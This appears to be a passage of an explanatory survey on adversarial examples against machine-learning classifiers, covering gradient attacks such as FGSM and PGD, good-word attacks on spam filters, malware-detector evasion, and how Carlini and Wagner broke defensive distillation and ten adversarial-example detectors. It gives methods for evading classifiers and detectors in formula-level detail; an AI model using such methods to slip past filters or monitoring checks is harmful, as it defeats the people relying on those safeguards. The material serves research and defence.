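# Adversarial inputs to deployed AI: security, privacy, ethics, and the cycle of attacks and defences

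## How a small change to an input can mislead a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges it, often by a change people do not notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that they could change an image-recognition network's prediction more or less at will with a perturbation too faint to see. An image altered to mislead one network also tended to mislead others, even those with a different number of layers or different training images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the colour values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a Google network then classified it as a gibbon.

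An adversarial example is an input to a trained model and does not change the model. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants corrupted records in the training data, and the resulting fault becomes part of the model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) surveys data poisoning among other attacks.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" for an email or "stop sign" for a photograph. A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three colour values per pixel, 150,528 in all, each between 0 and 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so they give the size of a change as a fraction such as 8/255. The classifier combines the values with its weights, the adjustable numbers set during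 training, to compute a score for each category, then picks the category with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear operation between layers.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model's scores are for a given input and its true label. It is close to zero when the model gives nearly all its confidence to the right category, and large when the model is confident and wrong. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the loss falls across a large set of labelled examples. The training program uses the gradient to determine which way to adjust each weight. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.

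An attacker can use the same calculus but hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. The gradient then gives a slope for each of the 150,528 colour values. The sign of each slope shows whether raising or lowering that value would make the model more wrong. The software that trains networks computes all the slopes quickly, in one backward pass.

### Budgets, threat models and measures

Testing whether a small change can mislead a classifier requires a definition of "small". The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. A norm is the rule for measuring that change. Under the maximum norm (ℓ∞), the size of a change is the largest shift in any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in the image shift by up to 8 steps at once. Under the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), the size is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, which permits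 a large shift in a few values if the rest stay the same. Neither norm is a good model of human sight. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the maximum norm as a stand-in for visual similarity and left better measures to future research. They also pointed out that a budget can be too large to make sense, since an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half the full range can turn any picture into uniform grey.

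The budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and design and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but can, for example, use a transfer attack, which means computing the adversarial example on their own model and then using it against the target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the defence and designs the attack to beat it.

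An attack's success depends a good deal on how much access to the network the attacker is assumed to have. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network hardened by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples computed as the model learns. They used the same seven-step method each time and tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 50.0% of the images correctly when the attacker could use the network's gradients, and 64.2% when the attacker had to work from an independently trained copy. When that copy had been trained only on ordinary images, the network classified 86.0% correctly, close to its 87.3% with no attack.

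Three measures recur throughout this subject. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and it can be much lower. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 94.1%, but a robust accuracy of 3.7% at a budget of 3/255 and 0.7% at 8/255. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack than the one tested might lower it further. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. It does not always equal 100% minus robust accuracy, because a model can make a mistake other than the one the attacker wanted, such as classifying a stop sign as a tree when the attacker wanted a speed-limit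 sign.

### One step, then many

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its true label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. Under a maximum-norm budget, moving a value by less than the full allowance gains nothing, so every value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacker then clips the result so that it remains a valid image (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). To make a chosen wrong label more likely, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step.

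One step was often enough to mislead a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested handwritten digits with ε at a quarter of the full range, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. They drove a small neural network to an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. But a single step makes poor use of a large ε. On ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) records one-step error rates that rise only from about 63% to 69% as ε increases sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale.

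The gradient describes the slope at the starting image only, and after a long step the slope may be quite different. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and measures the slope afresh each time:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change that fits within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
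4. Wherever a value now lies more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, set it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set the limit ε to 8 and the step size α to 2, on the 0–255 scale, and used seven steps in training and twenty in their hardest test. Seven steps of 2 could move a value 14 units from its starting point, so the projection is needed to keep it within 8. More steps lowered their hardened network's accuracy, from 56.1% under the one-step attack to 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty.

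PGD became the standard attack largely because of another experiment by the same group. For each of several test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment supports this conjecture for the networks they tested but does not prove it, and they acknowledged that there might be isolated inputs with much higher loss that gradient-based methods would not find.

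### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial inputs exist because small changes add up across very many dimensions. A linear classifier computes a score as a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, and assigns one category if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Adding a change η to the input changes the score by w·η. If the attacker gives each element of η the size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, every term in w·η is positive. For an input with n elements and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε·m·n.

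A 224 by 224 colour image has n = 150,528 colour values. If every weight has size 0.001 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314, the aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314, which is about 4.7. If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, the terms mostly cancel. The typical total then grows only with the square root of n, which is about 388, so the score moves by about 0.012. The aligned change has about 388 times the effect of the random one, even though both alter every colour value by the same amount. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, as is usual, a shift of 4.7 can take it from 91% confidence in one category to 91% confidence in the other.

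This explains why classifiers can cope with constant camera noise, which does not line up with their weights. It also explains why very simple models are vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial changes to raise the error of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Attacks transfer between models because they depend on the direction of the change, and the same directions tend to work on models trained for the same task. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

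Deep networks, however, are not linear. Many are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network behaves as a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a way to compute every region that a straight line through the input space crosses, and applies it to the line from a test image to its one-step adversarial version. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line of equal length in a random direction. If the linear account held strictly, it would have stayed in one. Nor did the slope stay roughly constant from region to region, which might have preserved the account as an approximation. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the test image by more than 250% on average.

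That result seems to me too strong to dismiss, but the arithmetic is still useful. The one-step attack works, and Mądry and colleagues observed that at small budgets it often finds much the same examples as PGD. I think the linear example explains why high dimension gives an attacker so much leverage, but only partly explains the behaviour of any particular deep network.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

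Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will learn useful features even if they are not robust or people cannot perceive them. An attacker can then mislead the model by reversing only the features that are not robust.

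Their main experiment tests this directly. They chose a wrong label for each CIFAR-10 training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network give that label, and relabelled the image to match. An obvious picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. Its accuracy was 63.3% when the wrong labels were random. When every image of a class was given the same wrong label, so that its visible content consistently pointed to a false answer, accuracy was still 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%. Crawford and colleagues repeated the work and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

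The second network learned from the perturbations, so they evidently carried real information about cats and dogs and were not just meaningless quirks of one network. This account also explains why perturbations transfer between models, since models trained on similar data will find similar fragile features.

The fragile-features explanation does not cover every case, and Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that it did. Following an earlier experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, Crawford and colleagues built adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Networks trained on these examples scored 11.3% and 7.8% on real photographs, no better than chance, so some adversarial examples are blind spots of a single model. To estimate how common these are, Crawford and colleagues checked how far each successful attack also shifted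 the outputs of four sister networks. At a perturbation budget of 3/255, about 40% of the attacks hardly changed the sister networks' outputs, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. On that evidence, fragile features account for most successful attacks at the budgets researchers usually test.

A network can be vulnerable even if it has learned no features. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, the usual design for images, with purely random weights. They proved that a single gradient step on the input will, with probability at least 0.95, flip the network's yes-or-no answer. For typical inputs, the step has a length of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean size of the input and d is the number of input values. This is essentially the smallest distance possible. The argument resembles the linear one.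 The network's score starts near zero, and its slope is steep and barely changes over the short distance needed to cross zero. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth non-linear operations, and it does not cover trained networks.

A more recent proposal attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker exploits this by nudging many overlapping features until the small disturbances add up. In toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, increasing superposition made the models more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could show only the second effect, and only through an indirect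 measure.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this with the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. In a toy data set with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the model drop all the weak features and keep all the strong ones. However, Elimadi defined "non-robust" features as thirty times weaker than the others, so an attack scaled to the whole input would overwhelm them almost by construction.

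Gorton and Lewis write that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) treats them as having several compatible causes, a view that fits the evidence better than any single explanation does.

### What changes when a model is in use

An error that is harmless in a laboratory, such as misclassifying a panda, becomes a security problem in a deployed system because someone may gain from it. Mądry and colleagues named malware detection, face recognition and the vision systems of autonomous cars as uses where such errors matter. Someone who writes malware benefits if a detector passes it as harmless, and will keep altering the program until that happens. Average accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to risk in these cases, because the attacker chooses the input.

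A person who does not want a camera to recognise them can use a perturbation to protect their privacy. The "attacker" is then the person seeking protection, and the "victim" is a surveillance system. Privacy is also at risk when a model leaks information about the people whose records it was trained on. Wang and Luan describe membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Some defences against adversarial examples make such leaks worse.

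The ethical questions are who bears a classifier's errors and who has a say in accepting them. Making a classifier more robust usually makes it less accurate on unaltered inputs. In the experiments of Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 87.8%. In a deployed system, that drop means more mistakes about people in everyday use, in exchange for protection against attacks that may never happen. The company that runs the system normally makes this choice without input from the people its errors affect, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car.

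## Spam filters, neural networks and the first broken defence, 2004–2016

Research on adversarial inputs began with email spam, ten years before Goodfellow and colleagues altered an image of a panda so that a classifier labelled it a gibbon. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004 and object to later papers that date it to 2014. They count the altered spam messages of 2004 and 2005 as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. Spammers don't need to hide their changes, as long as the sales pitch stays readable.

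### How added words get spam past a filter

The most popular statistical spam filter at the time was naive Bayes. It compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email, and it is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write its score as a sum:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

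The first term reflects the proportion of incoming email that is spam. Each word then adds a positive amount if it is more common in spam and a negative amount if it is more common in legitimate email. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The filter is therefore a linear classifier with one weight per word.

Suppose that half of all email is spam, so the first term is zero, and that the filter blocks any message it rates as more than 90% likely to be spam. That threshold corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or a score of 2.20. A spammer writes a message containing the first three words below, then adds the other three. The frequencies are invented.

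| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate email containing it | Contribution | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 10% | 0.5% | +3.00 | 3.00 |
| free | 30% | 6% | +1.61 | 4.61 |
| offer | 16% | 4% | +1.39 | 5.99 |
| meeting | 1% | 5% | −1.61 | 4.38 |
| attached | 2% | 8% | −1.39 | 3.00 |
| Thursday | 1% | 4% | −1.39 | 1.61 |

The original message scores 5.99, a 99.8% probability of spam. Adding the three extra words lowers the score to 1.61, or 83%, and the filter delivers the message even though it still contains all the words that marked it as spam.

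Spammers have to find out which words the filter trusts. Paul Graham, a programmer who did much to popularise Bayesian filtering, argued in December 2002 that they could not, because the most innocent words in someone's email are the names of friends and the vocabulary of their work, which differ for each recipient. Companies' opinions matched their commercial interests. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) noted that two companies selling other kinds of filter said that added words worked, while one selling a Bayesian filter said that they did not.

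John Graham-Cumming tested two attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter, and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004. In the first, he added random words to spam, but the filter delivered only 0.04% of the altered messages. In the second, each message also carried a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. Graham-Cumming used these alerts to train another Bayesian filter to identify which of the random words helped messages get past POPFile. After 10,000 messages to a single user, it had found a small set of words that would get a spam message through.

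Graham-Cumming considered this attack impractical, and a mail program can stop it by not loading remote images. The following month, in the mailing-list exchange *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) described an easier way to find the words, which was to collect uncommon ones from places online where his own email address appeared. About 40% of them counted as purely legitimate. This worked less well than the feedback attack, but it undercut Graham's argument, since much of a person's private vocabulary is on public web pages.

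### The filter and the spammer as players in a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the contest between spammer and filter as a game in which each side has gains and losses. In their experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for every spam delivered and lost 1 point for each word added, so a message could carry up to 20 extra words without a net loss. The filter lost 1 point for letting a spam through and at least 10 for blocking a legitimate message. The spammer's best strategy is to find the changes that lose the fewest points while bringing the message below the filter's threshold. If every added word loses the same number of points, the spammer does best by adding the words most typical of legitimate mail first.

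The filter can use the same calculation in reverse. For each incoming message, it calculates which ordinary spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into this one, then adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. This makes an email more suspicious if it is padded with the words a spammer would choose.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking legitimate email set at 10, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The filter that anticipated the spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the anticipating filter missed 164.

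These results depend on the filter having full information about the spammer's costs and strategy, while the spammer assumed that the filter was an ordinary one. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides adapt to each other over many rounds. In the word-adding version, the spammer's use of the best innocent words made them common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped them, they became innocent again, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

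### How many queries an attacker needs

A real spammer does not know the filter's weights, so Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an attacker could learn by sending test messages and seeing only whether the filter blocked them. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, then changes the words of one into those of the other, one at a time, until the filter's decision changes. This gives two messages that differ by a single word, one just above the threshold and one just below. The attacker can then test whether any word is a good one by adding it to the barely blocked message and seeing whether the filter accepts the result.

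Lowd and Meek proved that this kind of probing is efficient against any linear filter that checks only whether words are present. If every change counts equally, the attacker can find a disguise that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of words. The attacker starts with a message the filter accepts and repeatedly brings it closer to the ideal spam by undoing one change or replacing two changes with one, keeping each step only if the filter still accepts the message.

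They then trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled: a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail directly. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. At least half of the disguises used no more than 17% more word changes than the minimum needed, and none used more than 50% extra. These results leave out the runs that never found a starting pair, about 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy.

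An attacker who wants a reusable list of good words can manage with far fewer queries, or none. In *Good Word Attacks*, Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through:

| Method | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public word lists | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Use the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
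| Search for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The successful guesses were words that are frequent in news reports or general English but rare in spam. Random dictionary words backfired, because spammers had already stuffed so many into their messages that a random word suggested spam. Lowd and Meek reckoned that 100,000 queries would be reasonable for a spammer hoping to reach 10 million inboxes, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

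Ordinary tests would have favoured the maximum entropy filter, which let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes when no one was attacking, but it was easier to beat with queries. It gave some words much larger weights, so an attacker who found those words needed only a few of them to get spam through.

Frequent retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. The best-word attack cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maximum entropy. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as before. But the simulated attackers did not look for new words after the retraining. The defence works if the filter's operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek assumed and hoped was the case.

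According to Biggio and Roli, spammers also began putting their text inside attached images in 2005. Filter makers responded with software that read text from images, and spammers then added noise patterns that made the text unreadable to the software.

### Gradients against malware detectors

The early attacks worked on linear classifiers and others with simple boundaries. Some researchers hoped that more complicated boundaries would make classifiers harder to evade, and one earlier study of malware detectors had reported that they did. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) showed that attackers could use gradients as a general method that also worked on nonlinear classifiers. They attacked neural networks and support vector machines. A support vector machine places its boundary, which can be straight or curved, to leave the widest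 possible gap between two classes.

Their main target was a detector that identified malicious PDF files by their keywords. Removing content from a malicious PDF may break it, but adding content is easy, so the attacker could only increase the keyword counts. The attack was an early form of projected gradient descent, applied to keyword counts instead of pixels.

Following the gradient alone can lead to combinations of features unlike anything in the training data, where the detector's score is unreliable and the search may get stuck. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the altered file towards known legitimate files. The attacker may then have to make more changes, but the file is more likely to get through. They also described transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute on similar files and, if possible, labels those files by querying the real detector.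 *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a 2014 work on the same approach, reports that this attack reliably evaded the target detector.

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) reports that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade the linear support vector machine. The review credits these experiments with first showing that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable too.

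Biggio and colleagues also argued that an attacker should not stop as soon as the file crosses the boundary, because the defender could catch it by moving the threshold slightly. Their attack makes the detector as confident as possible in the wrong answer. How far an input crosses the boundary turned out to matter for image networks as well.

### Changes too small to see

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, also from 2013, Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for that label, keeping every pixel within the valid range, and adjusted the weighting to find the smallest change that worked.

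They tried this on small networks for handwritten digits; on AlexNet, then a leading photograph classifier; and on a network with about a billion adjustable numbers that Google researchers had trained on stills from YouTube. It worked on every image they tried. They altered photographs of various objects so that AlexNet labelled each of them "ostrich". Across 64 examples, pixel values shifted by an average of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on the usual 0–255 scale.

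Random noise was much less harmful than adversarial changes. A network still had 51% accuracy when noise made the digits hardly readable. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Adversarial examples transferred between networks less reliably than the paper's reputation suggests. Szegedy and colleagues split the digit images into two halves and trained networks on each. Examples computed against one network raised the error of a network trained on the other half to only 5.9%, compared with between 2% and 3% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to an average shift of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while equally large noise kept it below 3%. A change just large enough to make one network misclassify an image often fails on another network, but a larger change in the same direction is much more likely to work.

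Two early results suggested possible defences. Penalising large weights in a linear digit classifier more than doubled the change an attacker needed, from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the error on ordinary digits from 7.4% to 20%. Szegedy and colleagues also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data and replacing them with new ones as the network changed. A small network trained this way had an error below 1.2% on ordinary inputs, compared with about 1.3% for the best standard technique. They treated this as a way of improving accuracy and did not report whether the network had become harder to attack.

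They could not explain why adversarial inputs exist, but suggested that these inputs might be so rare that they almost never occur in a test set, yet lie close to nearly every ordinary input, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that small changes add up in a linear sum. Their one-step attack was also fast enough to run throughout training, so adversarial training could now be tested properly.

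In that first test, half of the training loss came from ordinary digits and half from one-step adversarial versions of them. The network's error under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. But the network was still very confident when it was wrong, at 81.4% on average. The test also used the same one-step attack as the training, so an attacker who took several smaller steps might do much better.

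### Defensive distillation

A different defence soon reported much larger gains. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique for training one network on another's outputs. It relies on the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

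Here zᵢ is the score for category i and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 40%, 33% and 27% at a temperature of 10.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record the probabilities it gives to every category.
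3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using those probabilities as the labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

An ordinary label records only that an image is a 7, while the first network's probabilities might also show that it looks a little like a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected that training the second network on this richer information would make its output change more gradually as an image was slightly altered, leaving an attacker less to exploit.

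Defensive distillation seemed to work in tests. Papernot and colleagues used their own attack, which alters a limited number of pixels, choosing those with the most influence on the output. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 95.9% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.9% to 5.1% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. It also shrank the gradients that attackers rely on by a factor of as much as 10³⁰, and the researchers attributed the network's resistance to this reduction.

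### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, showed in 2016 that the tiny gradients came from the arithmetic of the softmax and did not mean that the network had become robust. They published a short critique in July and followed it in August with a full set of attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

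At a temperature of 100, the softmax divides every score by 100, so the network has to learn scores about 100 times larger to express the same confidence. The scores stay large when the temperature goes back to 1. Suppose that in training the top category's score led the next by 5 after the division. The raw lead is 500, so at a temperature of 1 the runner-up's probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The gradient of the loss depends on the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label. When the network is right and its probabilities have rounded to exactly 1 and 0, the gap and the gradient are both zero, so a standard gradient attack has no direction to follow.

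The temperature doesn't change which category the network chooses, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. An attacker who has the network can therefore divide the scores by 100 before applying the softmax and get usable gradients for the same decisions. The defence had made the decision boundary harder to find using gradients, but had not moved it much further from the images.

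Carlini and Wagner's own attacks avoid the problem by working with the scores directly. The version for Euclidean distance looks for a change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. The second stays above its minimum until the chosen wrong category t scores higher than every other category by at least κ. The constant c balances the two, and the attack searches for the smallest c that succeeds. Since f contains no softmax, its slope does not vanish when the network gives one category a probability near 1.

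These attacks succeeded 100% of the time on both digits and CIFAR-10, with or without defensive distillation. They had no fixed limit on how much they could change an image, so the success rate alone shows little about the defence. The stronger evidence against it is that the changes stayed small, and that distillation made them only modestly larger.

Carlini and Wagner's second test did not need the defended network's gradients. They computed adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified by a large margin κ, then gave them to the distilled network. When κ was large enough, nearly all of them fooled the distilled network too. Biggio and colleagues had already argued, for malware, that an example crossing one boundary by a wide margin is likely to cross a similar one too.

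Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite defensive distillation as an example of a wider pattern in which most defences counter a particular attack, and an attacker needs only one method that the defence does not block. Defensive distillation had not blocked the original method, and the early attacks failed only because of how they computed the gradient.

### What researchers believed at the end of 2016

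By the end of 2016, researchers knew that adversarial examples affected both linear and non-linear models, in security software as well as image recognition, and that an attacker often did not need access to the target. They did not agree on why models were vulnerable. Adversarial training was the most promising defence left, but its protection looked narrow. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to ImageNet and found that it made networks robust to one-step attacks but not to multi-step attacks.

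Carlini and Wagner asked anyone proposing a new defence to attack it directly with the strongest methods available, and to show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network did not transfer to it. They did not conclude that defence was hopeless, and many researchers still expected to find one that would pass these tests. By Biggio and Roli's count, more than 150 papers on the subject appeared in the two years to the end of 2017.

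## Detectors and hidden gradients, 2017–2018

By the end of 2016, no one had found a reliable way to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly, and several research groups turned to detecting them, which looked easier. A detector only has to flag a tampered input so that the system can refuse to classify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the idea and evaded all of them.

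### The ten detectors

Three of the detectors used a neural network to recognise adversarial examples. One added an "adversarial" category to the classifier itself, another used a separate network that took the image as input, and the third used a separate network that took the outputs of the classifier's inner layers. Three more used principal component analysis, a standard method that breaks data into components and ranks them by how much the data vary along each. Two applied statistical tests to see whether an image, or a batch of images, resembled ordinary data. The last two disturbed the classification, one by blurring the image and the other by dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's neurons. Their designers hoped that this would change the labels of adversarial examples but not those of ordinary images.

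Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against three kinds of attacker. The weakest doesn't know there is a detector. The second knows the type of detector and its training method, but doesn't have its weights or the exact training data. The strongest knows everything about the detector, including its weights.

### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

The attack that Carlini and Wagner had used on defensive distillation looks for the smallest change that gives a chosen wrong category the highest score. With a detector in place, the altered image must also look ordinary to the detector. Carlini and Wagner combined the two requirements in one function, G, which acts like a classifier with an extra category for adversarial images:

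G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each ordinary category i

G(x)_adv = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the extra category

Here Z(x)ᵢ is the classifier's score for category i. D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive for images it classifies as adversarial and negative for those it classifies as ordinary. Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8. If D is 0.5, the extra category scores 1.5 × 8 = 12 and wins. If the attacker lowers D to −0.25, the extra category scores 6 and loses. The attacker runs the usual attack on G, aiming for one of the ordinary categories, and any image that succeeds has fooled both the classifier and the detector.

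The exact form of G matters because multiplying by the top score keeps the extra category on roughly the same scale as the others. If its score varied by several orders of magnitude, no single weighting of the size of the change against the success of the attack would work, and the search would fail even though adversarial examples existed.

The detector with the extra category flagged 98.5% of adversarial digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took it into account, every attack succeeded. The separate network that looked at the image did no better, going from 98% detection to none. The attacker had to make somewhat larger changes, and the average size of those changes is the best measure of how much each detector helped:

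| Detector | Images | Average change without it (ℓ2) | Average change with it (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra category | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network on the image | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Statistical test (kernel density) | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Several detectors performed badly even against attackers who did not know about them, because their designers had tested them only on weak attacks. The detector that read the inner layers caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the examples from their own attack and flagged 28% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the extra-category detector had to flag 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of adversarial ones. If 10 of every 1,000 images sent to a service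 were adversarial, a detector with those rates would flag 7 of them, along with 396 ordinary images.

One of the detectors based on principal components relied on a quirk of the test images. Adversarial digits had more weight on the last components than ordinary digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of the images, which are almost always blank in MNIST but which attacks usually alter slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the borders unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank borders.

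The kernel density test also worked only on digits. It compares an image's values in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images with the same label, and rejects the image if they are too far apart. For 80% of CIFAR-10 images, the adversarial version scored as more typical than the original.

Dropout, the detector that held up best, measures how much the network's answers vary as different neurons drop out. It seemed to work when Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a version of G, catching 60% of their adversarial examples. They then fixed a number of random dropout patterns and looked for one change that would fool the network under all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as before, but people still could not see them.

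### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

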